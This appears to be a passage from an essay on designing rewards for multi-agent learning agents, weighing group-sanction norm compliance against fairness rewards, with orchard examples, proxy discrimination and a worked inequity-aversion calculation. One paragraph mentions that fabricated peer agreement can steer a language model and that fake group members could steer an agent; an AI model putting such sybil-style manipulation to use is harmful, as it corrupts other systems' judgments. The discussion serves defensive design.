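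**Weighting whose disapproval counts**  In the example of the marked agents, only one member in ten zapped them. If the classifier counted members instead of zaps, only 10 percent would disapprove, and the agent would have no reason to join in. This helps against an aggressive minority but not against a prejudiced majority. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises the same problem with letting users vote on a robot's norms, since 51 percent could impose a rule on the other 49 percent.

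A designer could give more weight to the people a norm affects most, or ask members privately what they think. In an experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, a poll was enough to make most groups abandon an outdated convention, which suggests that private opinions can matter a great deal. The robot paper recommends focus groups that include marginalized people, but also warns that people can recommend norms that conflict with their own values. For example, staff who support equality at work might still choose a male voice for a robot that gives orders and a female one for a robot that provides care.

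Any such weighting becomes a target for manipulation. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that fabricated agreement among peers can steer a language model's answers. An attacker who can create fake members could similarly steer an agent that counts members, so the designer would need a way to verify who belongs to the group.

A designer can forbid some acts regardless of what the group approves of, for example by banning sanctions based on a permanent mark. This is the most dependable safeguard against harms the designer can name in advance. But if marked agents mostly work in the east half of the orchard, a classifier that cannot see the mark might learn to disapprove of agents there, with nearly the same effect. Testing the classifier on scenes that differ only in the mark would not reveal this, so the designer would also have to compare how often marked and unmarked agents are punished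 for the same behavior.

Fixed prohibitions can also become outdated or reflect only the designer's culture. The robot paper describes a hypothetical receptionist robot in western Europe that politely asks visitors to uncover their faces. Its designers may consider this ordinary courtesy, but some Muslim women would have good reason to object.

### Fairness rewards are not neutral either

Defenders of norm-compliance rewards can reply that an outcome-based reward also enforces a norm, the designer's idea of a fair distribution. The robot paper calls it paternalism when a few people choose the norms a robot will uphold for everyone else's good. The same criticism applies to a designer who sets a target of 45° or decides whose earnings to normalize. Members of the group may disagree with these choices, but they can't change a fairness reward by sanctioning the agent.

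A fairness reward can also sustain a harmful practice. Many of the players who punished in Abbink and colleagues' experiment said they did so for reasons of fairness, and Fehr and Schmidt's formula shows how fairness could motivate this punishment without any norm. Suppose three players contribute 20 units and the fourth contributes nothing. The contributors have 22 units each and the fourth has 42. If each contributor spends 2.5 units on fines, all four end up with 19.5. A contributor whose envy and guilt weights add up to at least 1.5 doesn't gain by spending less, because she would then have less than the fourth player and more than the other contributors. Even a selfish fourth player who expects these fines does better to contribute 20 and earn 26. Everyone then earns 26, but they would each have earned 30 if nobody had contributed. A reward that also counted the group's total earnings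 would weigh against this outcome, as a welfare check does against a bad norm.

When some agents can earn more than others, equality rewards have perverse effects, such as leading low earners to attack high earners that have done nothing wrong.

Some wrongs do not affect payoffs. If a group makes two kinds of agent use separate orchards and both harvests are equally large, the inequity penalty is zero and every agent exactly meets a 45° social value orientation target, but people would recognize this as segregation. A CNM agent could learn that enforcing the boundary was wrong if the excluded agents zapped the enforcers often enough to outweigh the enforcers' own zaps. An inequity-averse agent would learn nothing from the excluded agents' zaps unless they changed what somebody earned.
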